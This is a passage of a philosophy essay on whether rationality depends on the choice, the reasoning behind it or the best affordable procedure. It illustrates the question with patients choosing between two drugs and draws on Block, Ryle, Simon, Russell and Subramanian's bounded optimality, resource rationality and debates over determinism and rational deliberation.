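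In small cases, however, a complete table is practical. Suppose the leaflet for each pair of drugs gives two probabilities in whole percentages, and patients rate side effects from 0 to 100 in whole numbers. A complete table would need 101 × 101 × 101 = 1,030,301 entries, which would easily fit on a phone. We therefore cannot dismiss the table user on the ground that nobody could build her table.

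### Turning a thinking program into a table

McDermott's more serious objection to Block is that the table might be intelligent after all. He begins with a technique software engineers use to make programs run faster. If a program repeats a step three times, an engineer can replace the loop with three copies of the step without changing the results.

McDermott supposes that a program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it would have conscious experience. The program reads a message, works out a reply, updates its memory and repeats. Because the conversation lasts only an hour and the judge can type only finitely many messages, one could in principle unroll the program, step by step, into a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed these messages, reply with this". That list is equivalent to Block's table, and no step in the unrolling changes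 the program's behaviour. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

The lack of a sharp boundary does not prove that the two ends are alike. Nobody can say exactly when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed, but a single grain is not a heap. The table also contains the results of thinking done before the test began, because to fill in each reply someone had to run the original program on that conversation or do equivalent work. That would explain why the table can give Aunt Bertha's answers without doing anything that resembles her thinking.

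McDermott agrees with part of this. He excludes tables that people fill in by imagining each conversation, because a judge who used one would in effect be talking to those people after a delay. He and Block should therefore agree that when another person has worked out a drug table by hand, that person did the calculations behind its answers. They disagree about a table produced by automatically rewriting an intelligent program.

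### Ryle's regress

In his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that intelligent action requires prior thought. Block describes this as a direct attack on his own position. People can think well or badly, so if doing anything intelligently required first thinking about it intelligently, that thinking would require earlier thinking, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin. The same would be true of rational choice if every rational choice had to come from deliberation that the agent had rationally chosen to carry out.

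The best reply is that appropriate deliberation doesn't have to result from further deliberation. The calculating chooser multiplies and adds correctly because he has learned how, without needing to consider first whether to multiply. Broome's account of rule-following stops the regress by relying on a disposition to go on in a certain way rather than a prior decision to follow the rule.

This reply raises a problem, because if a disposition that the agent has never reasoned about can make a piece of reasoning rational, a disposition to choose well without reasoning might make a choice rational too. Ryle would welcome that conclusion, since he thought that to call a performance intelligent is to judge the person's skills and habits, not its hidden causes. A defender of the reasoning view has to add that the disposition must respond to the considerations that favour an option. Knowing how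 to weigh side effects meets this condition, but a preference for early letters does not.

### Skill and habit

Much of what people do well involves no deliberation that they notice. A driver brakes when a child runs into the road. An experienced pharmacist may see at once that a dose is wrong. If procedural rationality required people to weigh options consciously, these would be poor examples of it, which seems absurd.

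Simon reported research showing that expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 branches of possible play before a move. They rely on a large store of familiar patterns in memory and on procedures for using them. Simon put this knowledge at the core of their procedural rationality.

The idea of acting for a reason fits skilled action even better, because acting for a reason does not require deliberation. The driver brakes because there is a child in the road, and would not have braked for something she recognised as a shadow. Ryle made a similar point about a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who does not plan each step but pays attention to what he is doing and is ready for trouble. By contrast, someone who sets out for the office on a Saturday morning out of blind habit is not responding to any reason for going there.

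Simon's chess research makes Block's contrast less sharp, since a memory full of patterns somewhat resembles a table. But a chess player can use a familiar pattern in a position nobody has seen before, and can search ahead to check whether the usual response works. Block's machine can only use its stored conversations. The difference seems to be one of degree, and Block does not say how much flexibility a system needs to count as intelligent.

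### Sound reasoning and poor choices

People can also reason well and still choose badly. In experiments that Simon describes, subjects had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols were X and 30% were O. They could have been right 70% of the time by always predicting X. Almost all of them looked for a pattern instead and ended up guessing X about 70% of the time, which made them right only 58% of the time:

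0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Someone who always said X because it was his favourite letter would have beaten the subjects. But looking for a pattern is sensible if one doesn't know that the sequence is random, so it would be harsh to call them less rational than him.

The forgetful chooser is a harder case. When side effects count for 30, she multiplies and compares the totals correctly but takes the worse drug, because she has left out something she knows. Laurier allows for cases like this, in which a rational process starts from a rational basis but leads to an action that is not rational given everything the agent believes and wants. In a weak sense, such a person is rational in acting. To be rational in the stronger sense that interests him, she must also do what is rational given all her other attitudes and be rational in having them.

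Laurier's stronger standard prevents good reasoning from excusing a poor choice, but it makes the quality of the choice a separate condition. One could try to avoid this by saying that the forgetful chooser's deliberation was not appropriate, since good deliberation takes account of everything relevant. That seems right in her case. But if deliberation were appropriate only when it led to the best choice, the quality of the reasoning would depend entirely on the quality of the choice, and the reasoning view would not provide an independent standard. To provide one, it has to allow that good reasoning sometimes leads to poor choices.

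### The calculating chooser and the table user

The chooser who calculates meets every version of the standard. He deliberates appropriately, he chooses drug A because of its chance of a cure and despite its side effects, and A is the better drug given all he believes and wants. He could be wrong about his own motives, but nothing in the example suggests that he is.

The table user is harder to assess because the example leaves out why she trusts the table. Suppose she knows that a careful statistician compiled it and that it has proved accurate before. She can then reason that the table gives A as the answer, that the table is reliable, and that she should therefore take A. This is good reasoning, even though she does not know how the statistician reached the answer. She and the calculating chooser both act for good reasons, though his are reasons why A is better and hers are reasons to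 believe that it is. If she had compiled the table herself a year earlier, she would be relying on her own past calculations, much as he might rely on a total he had written down.

Now suppose that she found the table in a drawer and follows it with no idea who made it or whether it is accurate. She makes the same choices as the calculating chooser, but she has no good reason to follow the table. On the reasoning view, she is no more rational in taking A than the alphabetical chooser is, although her procedure is better.

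The patient who trusts the statistician has made her own judgement that the statistician is reliable, even if she did not do the calculations. Block's machine, a lookup-table agent, makes no such judgement because it only searches its table. Someone who thinks that rational choice requires acting for a reason can therefore count the patient as rational and deny that the machine is, even when all their choices match.

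## The view that the best affordable procedure counts

The standards discussed so far, whether they apply to the choice or to the reasoning behind it, leave out the time and effort that thinking takes. A slow answer can be worthless. An essay in the online magazine Edge gives the example of someone deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is likely to come too late. Thinking is something an agent does, so we can ask whether it is worth the time and effort, as we can with any other act.

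Suppose each patient has rated dozens of possible side effects. Weighting the ratings by the probabilities in the leaflet and adding them up gives a total loss of 10 in half of all cases and 30 in the other half. The patient already has every figure, but doing the sum delays treatment, which lowers utility by 8.

| Procedure | Side effects cost 10 | Side effects cost 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
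| Calculate, if delay were free | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Calculate, with delay costing 8 | 62 | 52 | 57 |
| Always take A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Always take B | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If delay did no harm, a patient who calculates which drug to take would average 5 points more than one who always takes A or always takes B. But when calculating causes a delay that takes 8 points off the result, either fixed rule does better than calculating, even though each picks the worse drug in half the cases. If the patient can instead look up the answer in a reliable table, and the delay takes off only 2 points, the average is 63, which is higher than for calculating or either fixed rule.

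### The value of a computation

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and effort spent deliberating. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed a method based on this idea for controlling a program's thinking step by step. As Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) explain in *Selecting Computations*, such a program has to decide which computations to do as well as which action to take in the world. Russell and Wefald tried the method on the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

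They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the choice minus the cost of computing. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a version for a single step:

mVOC(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

Here sₜ is the agent's state after t units of thought, V is the expected utility of the option that looks best in that state, and κ is the utility lost by thinking for one more unit. A patient who has not done the sum expects 60 from either drug. After doing it, she would be equally likely to choose A, expecting 70, or B, expecting 60, for an average of 65. If the sum takes one unit of thought and κ is 8, its value is 65 − 60 − 8 = −3, so she should choose without doing it.

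The gain of 5 before costs equals the value of reading the leaflet for a patient who has not seen it. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011) explains the resemblance by treating the value of a computation's result as a special case of the value of information. In one example, someone must decide whether a number is prime. Knowing the answer would guarantee him a utility of 10, so if his best algorithm gives him only about 1, the answer is worth close to 9. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* reports using a similar measure in a high-stakes medical domain to control how much effort a program spends on a problem before acting.

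Looking only one step ahead can be misleading. If adding up the first half of the ratings could never change the patient's choice, that step has no value on its own, so a patient who considered one step at a time would never start, even when the whole sum was worth the effort. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) use the fact that the true value of a computation lies between this short-sighted estimate and the value of perfect information. Their algorithm learns from experience which computations to choose.

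The classical theory also assumes that, apart from the time and resources it uses, further computing cannot be expected to make a choice worse, because an agent can always ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for agents built on language models. It may fail because the text a language model writes becomes part of its input, so the model cannot simply ignore it.

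Deciding what to compute can still improve results. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares agents that explicitly choose what thinking to do with agents that do not. At the main budget settings, the agents that chose did better in every matched comparison, across four benchmarks and three leading models. They also used more of their computing budget, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing and not from choosing it well. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes an experiment that would help to separate these effects. Researchers would assign computing budgets at random, keeping the model and the problem the same, and measure how the chance of a correct answer changes.

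### From computations to programs

A patient who asks whether the sum is worth doing spends time on that question. If answering it takes half as long as the sum, she loses 4 points and ends up with 56 after correctly deciding to take A without doing the sum. She could first consider whether the question is worth asking, but that would take time too.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. They propose assessing programs instead, because designers have control over programs, and programs generate both the computations and the actions. They compare four standards:

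- **Perfect rationality:** at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given its information. No real agent can do this outside trivial environments.
- **Calculative rationality:** the agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started deliberating. A chess program could meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long.
- **Metalevel rationality:** for each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations and action. This is how Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality.
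- **Bounded optimality:** the agent runs the program that does best, on average, on its machine in its environment.

To define bounded optimality exactly, let L be the set of programs that machine M can run, and let p(E) be the probability of each environment E that the agent might face. V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when M runs program l in E. The value of a program is its average over the environments, and the best program has the highest value:

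V(l, M) = Σ p(E) V(l, M, E)

l* = argmax V(l, M), over all l in L

Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs the machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify such a program.

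The definition does not restrict how a program reaches its choices. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent first by its behaviour, and allow that a good agent might do no thinking. The process still matters, though, because it takes time. The calculating chooser and the table user would take the same drug in every case, but the table user has the better program if looking up an answer is quicker than working it out.

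### Sorting letters

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. It must sort each letter before the next one arrives, and it can't predict when that will be. The designer has several neural networks that differ in speed and accuracy, and can program the machine to run one of them or several in turn. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

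In a simple case, three networks take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and read 20%, 50% and 70% of postcodes correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a late answer is worth nothing. Each network's score is its chance of finishing in time multiplied by its accuracy:

2-second network: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

5-second network: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

7-second network: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

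The most accurate network is therefore not the best one to run. Running all three in order doesn't improve the score, which stays at 0.25, because accuracy here rises in exact proportion to running time.

A quick first attempt helps when extra time brings diminishing returns. Suppose the 2-second network is right 60% of the time and the 7-second network 90%. Alone, they score 0.48 and 0.27. If the machine runs the quick network and then the slow one, it has only the quick answer when the next letter arrives between 2 and 9 seconds, and the better answer after that:

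0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.51

Russell and Subramanian simulated a larger version with 40 networks, whose accuracy rose steeply with running time and then levelled off. The machine could also put unread letters in a reject bin. At the most productive rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The sequence's advantage grew when arrival times varied more.

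They also considered tasks with a fixed penalty for each second of delay instead of a deadline. They proved that the best program for their simple machine on such tasks is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. The patients face a problem of this kind. Always taking A scores 60 with no penalty, while calculating scores 65 − 8 = 57.

### Applying the idea to people

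Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes. The theory closest to Russell and Subramanian's is resource rationality, which treats the human mind as a machine with limited time and computing power. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths propose understanding human thinking as the optimal use of those resources.

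Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, contrasts this approach with decades of research claiming that people systematically violate the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. Some of these apparent errors may result from a good procedure when thinking takes time and effort. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial guess often stop short of the correct value. Stopping there can still be the best policy if each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before.

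In *Resource Rationality*, Icard describes the theory as both a standard for judging decisions and a source of hypotheses about how the mind works. If researchers using it for both purposes adjust their assumptions about the time and effort thinking takes until people's behaviour turns out to be optimal, they have not shown that people choose well. They need independent evidence for those assumptions, which experiments on planning can help provide.

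The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's theory of ecological rationality starts from the environment instead of the effort of thinking, and counts a heuristic, or rule of thumb, as rational to the extent that it suits the environment in which someone uses it. One example is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person goes through a list of clues, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first one that distinguishes the cities, such as one being a capital and the other not. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 sets of real data. Regression did slightly better on the cases used to fit it, with 77% correct against 75%. On new cases take-the-best was right more often, by 71% to 68%, because regression had partly fitted chance patterns in the earlier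 cases.

A simple rule can therefore do better than a more complex method even when thinking takes no time or effort. In the drug example, by contrast, always taking A beats calculating only because of the delay, so a fast enough calculator would do better than the rule. Gigerenzer also objects to defining rationality as the best solution under constraints, because accounting for the time and effort of thinking can make that solution harder to find. Under bounded optimality, the agent doesn't have to find the best solution itself, but someone may still have to.

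### Whether a poor choice can be rational

A patient who always takes A gets 50. If her ratings happen to add up to 30, calculating would have given her 52, even after subtracting the loss from delay. On the view that only the choice counts, she chose wrongly, because her own figures imply B is better. Someone who thinks the best affordable procedure counts can reply that she had no affordable way to find this out.

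The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses the principle that "ought implies can" as a reason to let people's limits shape the standards for judging them. The principle can help defend her only if we are already judging procedures. She can take B by picking up the other bottle, but she cannot follow a procedure that picks B in exactly the right cases without any delay.

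Russell and Subramanian define optimality for programs rather than actions, so concluding that every choice the best program makes is rational requires a further premise. That premise would explain an action's rationality by the rule that produced it, whereas Laurier thinks a rule is rational because of the actions it leads to.

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about rule utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it follows the rules with the best consequences. In 1956 J. J. C. Smart accused its supporters of "rule worship" because they would follow a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. The accusation is weaker against the patient because it is not clear to her that breaking her rule would help. If a pharmacist had already told her that her ratings added up to 30, she could have used that fact with almost no effort, and a procedure that left it out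 would no longer be the best one available.

The best program may still make mistakes that would be easy to avoid in the case at hand. Adding an exception for a rare case might slow the program down in every other case or use memory needed for something else. It then seems best to say both that the agent is rational to run the program and that the choice is a mistake, though one that was worth risking.

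### Which cases count

The alphabetical chooser also always takes A, and he does so without delay. When delay lowers the result by 8, his average of 60 beats the calculating chooser's. If his future cases include other drugs whose names have nothing to do with their quality, his rule will do no better than a coin toss in those cases, so how we judge the rule depends on which cases we include.

How common each kind of case is matters too. Suppose delay costs only 3, and let s be the share of cases in which side effects count for 30. The averages are:

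Calculate: 67 − 10s

Always take A: 70 − 20s

Always take B: 60

Always taking A is best when s is below 0.3, calculating is best when s is between 0.3 and 0.7, and always taking B is best when s is above 0.7. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.6, always taking A goes from the best of the three procedures to the worst, although the procedure itself hasn't changed.

Narrowing the set of cases does not solve the problem. If the set contains only one case, in which side effects count for 30, the best program names B immediately and scores 60. Judging a procedure on that case alone amounts to judging the choice itself. Epistemologists face a similar difficulty, called the generality problem, when they define a justified belief as one that comes from a reliable method. The same belief can come from a method that is reliable under one description and unreliable under another.

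Russell and Subramanian let the designer specify the environments and their probabilities. Their "universal" program can remove some of the dependence on time pressure by running, in turn, the programs suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. In their example, this program does better than one built for a particular pattern of deadlines, if it runs on a machine four times as fast. But the designer still has to specify which letters, or which patients, to expect.

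The most defensible set of cases is probably those the agent has reason to expect, weighted by their probabilities. Like expected utility, this standard depends on the agent's evidence, and it prevents critics from choosing the cases after seeing the results. For a beetle or a simple program that has no expectations, the assessor still has to choose the cases.

### Who has to choose the program

Russell and Subramanian's definition doesn't require anyone to have chosen the program for a good reason. A program that someone typed at random would be bounded-optimal if no other program did better on the same machine. The patient with the table from the drawer may therefore meet this standard, although she has no good reason to trust the table.

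*Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) describes a more demanding ideal, in which an agent decides how much to reason by considering its own circumstances, abilities and limitations. The agent also selects its own "laws of thought", the rules that govern its automatic reasoning. Unlike the alphabetical chooser, a patient who realised that doing the sum would take more effort than it was worth, and therefore adopted the rule of always taking A, would come close to this ideal. But an agent needs some laws of thought to select others, so it must rely on some that it did not select.

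Requiring the agent to make the selection would also disqualify many useful habits that people got from evolution or upbringing. Whose utility the program serves seems to matter more. Natural selection favours traits that help genes spread, which may not be what a person wants. Designers have their own aims too, and Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, as part of the problem the designer has to solve. Suppose a drug company builds a program that recommends A to everyone because A is more profitable. The program could be bounded-optimal by the company's utilities and still be bad for patients to follow.

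How someone selected the program is still useful evidence of whether it will work on new cases. A table that a statistician has tested on thousands of cases will probably work on the next one, whereas a table someone found in a drawer may have been right so far by luck.

### Artificial agents with limited time

For most software, programmers can check whether an answer is correct without asking how much time or memory it took to produce. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that AI agents may need a different standard, because they form their own plans with limited information, time and resources. Under that standard, an agent could behave correctly even if it failed to reach its goal, as long as the failure was reasonable given what it knew and could do.

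Foster suggests several ways to make this precise. One is to limit the agent's regret, the difference between its results and those of the best policy with full information. Another is to set a threshold for results that are good enough. He also proposes a "safety envelope", a set of states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goals. Since it may be impossible to check every plan an agent might produce, he recommends enforcing such limits with a separate, simpler mechanism. These are proposals for research rather than tested methods. In the drug example, they would allow a machine to give A to everyone when calculating takes too long, but not if A could kill some patients.

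*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses the assumption that makes the hurried patient look irrational. Standard decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that agents can work out every relevant mathematical fact. Suppose an agent can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, but that is probably infeasible. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is 0.6.

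Their theory concerns an agent that faces a long series of decisions and has a collection of hypotheses about how to choose. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get, and it has to meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in those tests grows without limit.

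Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a remote digit of π, which it cannot predict, and a guaranteed amount x. If it meets both conditions, it learns to take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the guaranteed amount when x is above 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. The hypothesis with the highest bid controls the next choice, pays the reward it predicted and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards run short of funds and lose influence.

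On this theory, the agent selects its own way of choosing by trying the alternatives, and the relevant cases are the ones it actually meets. But the guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent can meet the conditions and still make any finite number of bad choices in a row. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, arguing that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. A bounded-optimal program has the best expected results from the start, but such programs are generally hard to design. The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues describe can be built with a general method, but it does not guarantee a good result for a patient who has to choose a drug only once.

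## Whether a fully determined choice can be rational

If determinism is true, the state of the world before the four patients were born, together with the laws of nature, fixed which drug each of them would take. It also fixed how they would get there. The calculating chooser was always going to do his sums, and the alphabetical chooser was always going to go by the name. Some philosophers conclude that neither of them chose rationally. Their argument has three premises:

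1. If a choice is determined, earlier physical causes are enough to produce it.
2. If physical causes are enough to produce a choice, reasons do no work in producing it.
3. If reasons do no work in producing a choice, the choice is not rational.
4. So no determined choice is rational.

Premise 3 comes from the view that a choice's rationality depends on the reasoning behind it. Someone who thinks it depends only on the choice itself can reject the premise, because A is the better drug whatever caused the patient to choose it. The argument doesn't threaten bounded optimality either, since Russell and Subramanian define it for programs running on physical machines.

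The argument is really against the idea that physics accounts for everything people do, rather than against determinism in particular. Premise 2 doesn't mention determinism, and a similar premise would be just as plausible if physical causes and chance together produced every choice, as they may do in our world if the usual reading of quantum mechanics is right.

### From Epicurus to Lucas

The argument goes back to Epicurus. Around 300 BC, he wrote that people who think everything happens by necessity cannot criticise anyone for disagreeing, since on their view the disagreement happens by necessity too. He added that determinists who argue with an opponent treat the opponent as responsible for talking nonsense.

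C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, gave the best-known modern version of this argument in his 1947 book *Miracles*. He argued against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. Lewis claimed that we stop trusting a belief when we learn that it has irrational causes, and that if naturalism is true, all beliefs have such causes, including the belief in naturalism.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied at Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948 that we distrust beliefs caused by wishful thinking, an irrational cause, because it often leads people into error. The firing of neurons is a nonrational cause, and gives us no such reason for distrust. Anscombe also pointed out that people who ask why someone believes something may want different kinds of answer. A physiologist's explanation can be complete as physiology and still leave out the person's reasons. She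 held that a thought is rational, whatever caused it, if the person has good reasons for it and those really are their reasons.

Lewis accepted the distinction between irrational and nonrational causes and rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. The new version bears on Anscombe's phrase about reasons that really are the person's own. If a patient believes that drug A is better because he sees that the figures support it, seeing this must help cause his belief. Lewis did not think it could if nonrational causes already fully explained the belief. This is premise 2, and most of the later debate is about whether it is true.

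The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave a different argument in the 1960s, based on a theorem of Kurt Gödel. For any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true sentence that cannot be proved from the rules. Lucas argued that if physical laws fixed people's reasoning, it would amount to such a set of rules, yet people can see that the unprovable sentence is true. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about rules as complicated as those that would describe a human brain.

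### An argument from simplicity

Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1972), in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments*, add that Lucas's argument would at most show that physics cannot explain human thinking, not that people choose freely. They also reject most earlier attempts to prove that determinism undermines itself, because these attempts start from the assumption that causes and good reasons exclude each other. They try to avoid this assumption in their own argument. They define determinism as any theory on which people are always mistaken to think they choose freely among alternatives.

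1. Determinists offer their view as a hypothesis, and claim that we ought to prefer it because it explains the experience of choosing more simply than free choice does.
2. This "ought" expresses a norm, roughly that people who want an explanation should not add needless complications.
3. People can follow the norm or break it, so something must account for which they do.
4. It cannot be causal determination. If it were, determinists and their opponents would each be caused to say "you ought to agree with me", and neither "ought" would have more authority than the other.
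5. It must therefore be free choice, so anyone who argues for determinism implies that someone is able to choose freely.

The conclusion is modest, since Boyle and colleagues do not claim that anyone has ever made a free choice, only that someone can.

Step 4 is the weak step because it relies on the claim that determinists can exclude a rival view only by stopping people from stating it. Excluding a view in an argument means showing that the evidence favours another one. If a working calculator displays 12 as the sum of 5 and 7 and a faulty one displays 13, physical causes produced both answers, but the second is still wrong. Boyle and colleagues reply that opponents can dispute any standard of good evidence that a determinist proposes. That is true, but people who believe in free choice have to defend their own standards against the same kind of challenge.

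### False, or impossible to believe rationally

Suppose premises 1 to 3 are true and apply to beliefs as well as choices. Then if determinism is true, nobody believes it rationally. This does not show that determinism is false, a point David Wiggins made about a related argument. Perhaps the causes of our beliefs undermine all of them equally, and nobody can know this for that reason.

Chevarie-Cossette (2019), in *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?*, distinguishes claims that refute themselves from claims that are self-defeating to believe. The claim "No universal claim is true" refutes itself, because it is a universal claim. If a student comes to believe that he will not acquire a single justified belief today, his belief is self-defeating. The claim is consistent and could easily be true, but if it is, he isn't justified in believing it. Epicurus's argument could show at most that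 determinism, or the denial of free will, is self-defeating to believe.

To get from "nobody could rationally believe determinism" to "determinism is false", opponents need only add that someone has at some time believed or chosen something rationally. Most determinists would agree with that, so to avoid the conclusion they have to reject one of the original premises. A self-defeating belief is also a bad one to keep, since it is either false or unsupported by reasons.

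Chevarie-Cossette concludes that the charge of self-defeat fails, partly because people can be rational when they have no real alternative. Giving in to a conclusive argument is not irrational, even for someone who cannot resist it. A heroin addict in treatment acts rationally by taking the safe dose a doctor provides, whether or not he can refuse it. But Chevarie-Cossette thinks people who deny free will can still learn something from Epicurus. They must either accept that we have real alternatives or give up the principle that people ought to do only what they can do.

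### Searle's gap

In his 2001 book *Rationality in Action*, John Searle argued that people can act rationally only where they could have acted irrationally. A patient who has worked out from the figures that one option is better still has to decide, and he does not experience the figures as determining his decision. Searle called this the gap between reasons and decision. He described further gaps between deciding and starting to act, and between starting and carrying on. If a craving is enough to make an addict take a drug, then on Searle's view reasons cannot guide him.

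There is some truth in this, because it makes little sense to praise the reasoning of something that could never go wrong. But an agent can be capable of mistakes without being able to make one in exactly the same circumstances. The calculating chooser might have made a mistake if the sum had been longer or he had slept badly, and determinism allows for that. Searle also wanted it to be possible for the same patient, with the same reasons and the same brain, to have chosen either option. It is hard to see what this adds, because a patient who saw that A was better and could not have brought himself to take B seems no less rational than one who might have taken B for no reason.

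Searle conceded that the experience of a gap may be an illusion, but he held that we have to presuppose the gap whenever we decide what to do.

### Causes that work through reasons

A. J. Ayer answered the argument by distinguishing two meanings of "because". A calculator adding 5 and 7 displays 12 because of the currents in its circuits, and also because 5 and 7 make 12. The two explanations are compatible. Ayer thought the same was true of people, who believe things both because of what happens in their brains and because of the evidence.

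James Jordan objected in 1969 that calculators get the right answers because people built them to meet standards that people already recognised. If people are determined in the same way, he argued, it is a matter of luck whether their own beliefs meet those standards, and they could never find out whether they do. Boyle and colleagues, who also oppose determinism, think Jordan begs the question by assuming that awareness of the evidence cannot be among the causes that fix what people believe. A determinist can explain how people came to have reliable minds without a designer by pointing out that such minds help them survive. This explanation is more convincing for judgements about food and predators than for judgements about metaphysics.

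Adolf Grünbaum argued that a belief can be rational even if it is fully determined. True and false beliefs both have causes, so having a cause cannot be what makes a belief unwarranted. Warrant depends on the kind of cause, and a belief is warranted if someone holds it in response to evidence. Anyone who thinks a caused belief must be forced on us is confusing causation with compulsion. Grünbaum added that we would have no reason to expect an uncaused belief to fit the world better than one picked at random.

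The four patients illustrate his point. If determinism is true, it is true of all of them, so it can't explain why the calculating chooser switches to B when side effects count for 30 and the alphabetical chooser does not. They differ because only the calculating chooser's brain responds to the considerations that favour a drug.

The worry behind premise 2 remains. Karl Popper wrote that if determinism is true, people who think they believe it because of an argument's logic are deceiving themselves, since purely physical conditions produced the belief. In writing "purely", Popper assumes that these conditions do not include recognising a good argument. Davidson, who thought that reasons cause actions, argued in 1970 that each mental event is also a physical event. On his view, noticing that side effects count for 30 is an event in the brain, and it is part of what causes the patient to take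 B.

Jaegwon Kim objected that even if the noticing is a neural event, it may produce the choice entirely through its physical properties, and the fact that it is a thought about side effects may make no difference. One reply is that the same reasoning would seem to show that an infection cannot cause a fever, because the movements of molecules are enough to account for the fever. Kim tried to show that the problem arises only for the mind, and philosophers still disagree about whether he succeeded. But the problem concerns how minds relate to matter, and it would be just as hard if physical causes left some things to chance.

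### Whether chance would help

Suppose that a chance event in the calculating chooser's brain makes him take B one time in twenty, even when he has worked out that A is better. His average falls from 70 to

0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 60 = 69.5

If chance is added at the moment a person chooses, his choice is no longer determined, but he chooses slightly worse and responds less to his reasons. If determinism leaves no room for rationality, chance alone does not create any.

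Chance may be more useful earlier in a decision. In *The Two-Stage Solution to the Problem of Free Will*, Bob Doyle proposes that chance helps generate options, which the person then evaluates and selects in an "adequately determined" way. A random association might remind a patient of a third drug that is better than both A and B. But a computer can generate unexpected options with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose outputs only look random, and the patient would benefit just as much from those. Real chance has an advantage mainly against an opponent who could predict a deterministic method's next move.

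Defenders of libertarian free will, the view that people choose freely and that determinism is therefore false, usually deny that a free choice happens by chance. They say the person settles it. Davor Pećnjak defends such a view in an article in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2026), appealing to the experience of deliberating and to recent findings on how people inhibit actions. If these considerations show that people have genuine alternatives, determinism is false, but they would not by themselves show that people need such alternatives to be rational.

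### Deliberating while believing in determinism

Peter van Inwagen holds that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows that they believe both are possible. Determinists believe that only one is, so if van Inwagen is right, they contradict themselves every time they deliberate.

Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, begins with a simple counterexample. He deliberated one morning about what to wear, taking into account the weather and whom he might meet, and he believed in determinism the whole time. Critics can reply that he deliberated but did not do so rationally, since his beliefs were inconsistent. To answer them, Caruso adopts two conditions on rational deliberation from Derk Pereboom:

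- **Openness:** for each option, the agent is not certain that she will take it or that she won't, and she does not believe that taking it conflicts with anything she treats as settled.
- **Efficacy:** the agent believes that if she deliberated and judged an option best, she would normally take it as a result.

Openness in this sense concerns what the agent knows. A patient who believes in determinism thinks the past has already fixed which drug she will take, but she doesn't know which. To work it out from the laws of physics, she would need far more information and time than anyone has. As far as she can tell, she may take drug A or drug B.

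The efficacy condition answers another of van Inwagen's examples. Someone is in a room with two doors and believes that one is locked, but doesn't know which. As Dana Nelkin observes, he can deliberate about which handle to try, but apparently not about which door to open. As far as he knows, either door could be the unlocked one, so the first condition doesn't explain the problem. Determinists also seem to be always in his position, because they believe that all their options except one are closed.

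Pereboom answers that the man in the room does not believe his deliberation would be effective. If he judged it best to leave by the locked door, he would still be in the room. The patient does not think her deliberation about the drugs would be ineffective. If she judged B best, she would take B. Under determinism, she would have judged B best only if something earlier had been different, but the efficacy condition allows that.

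### Manipulated deliberators

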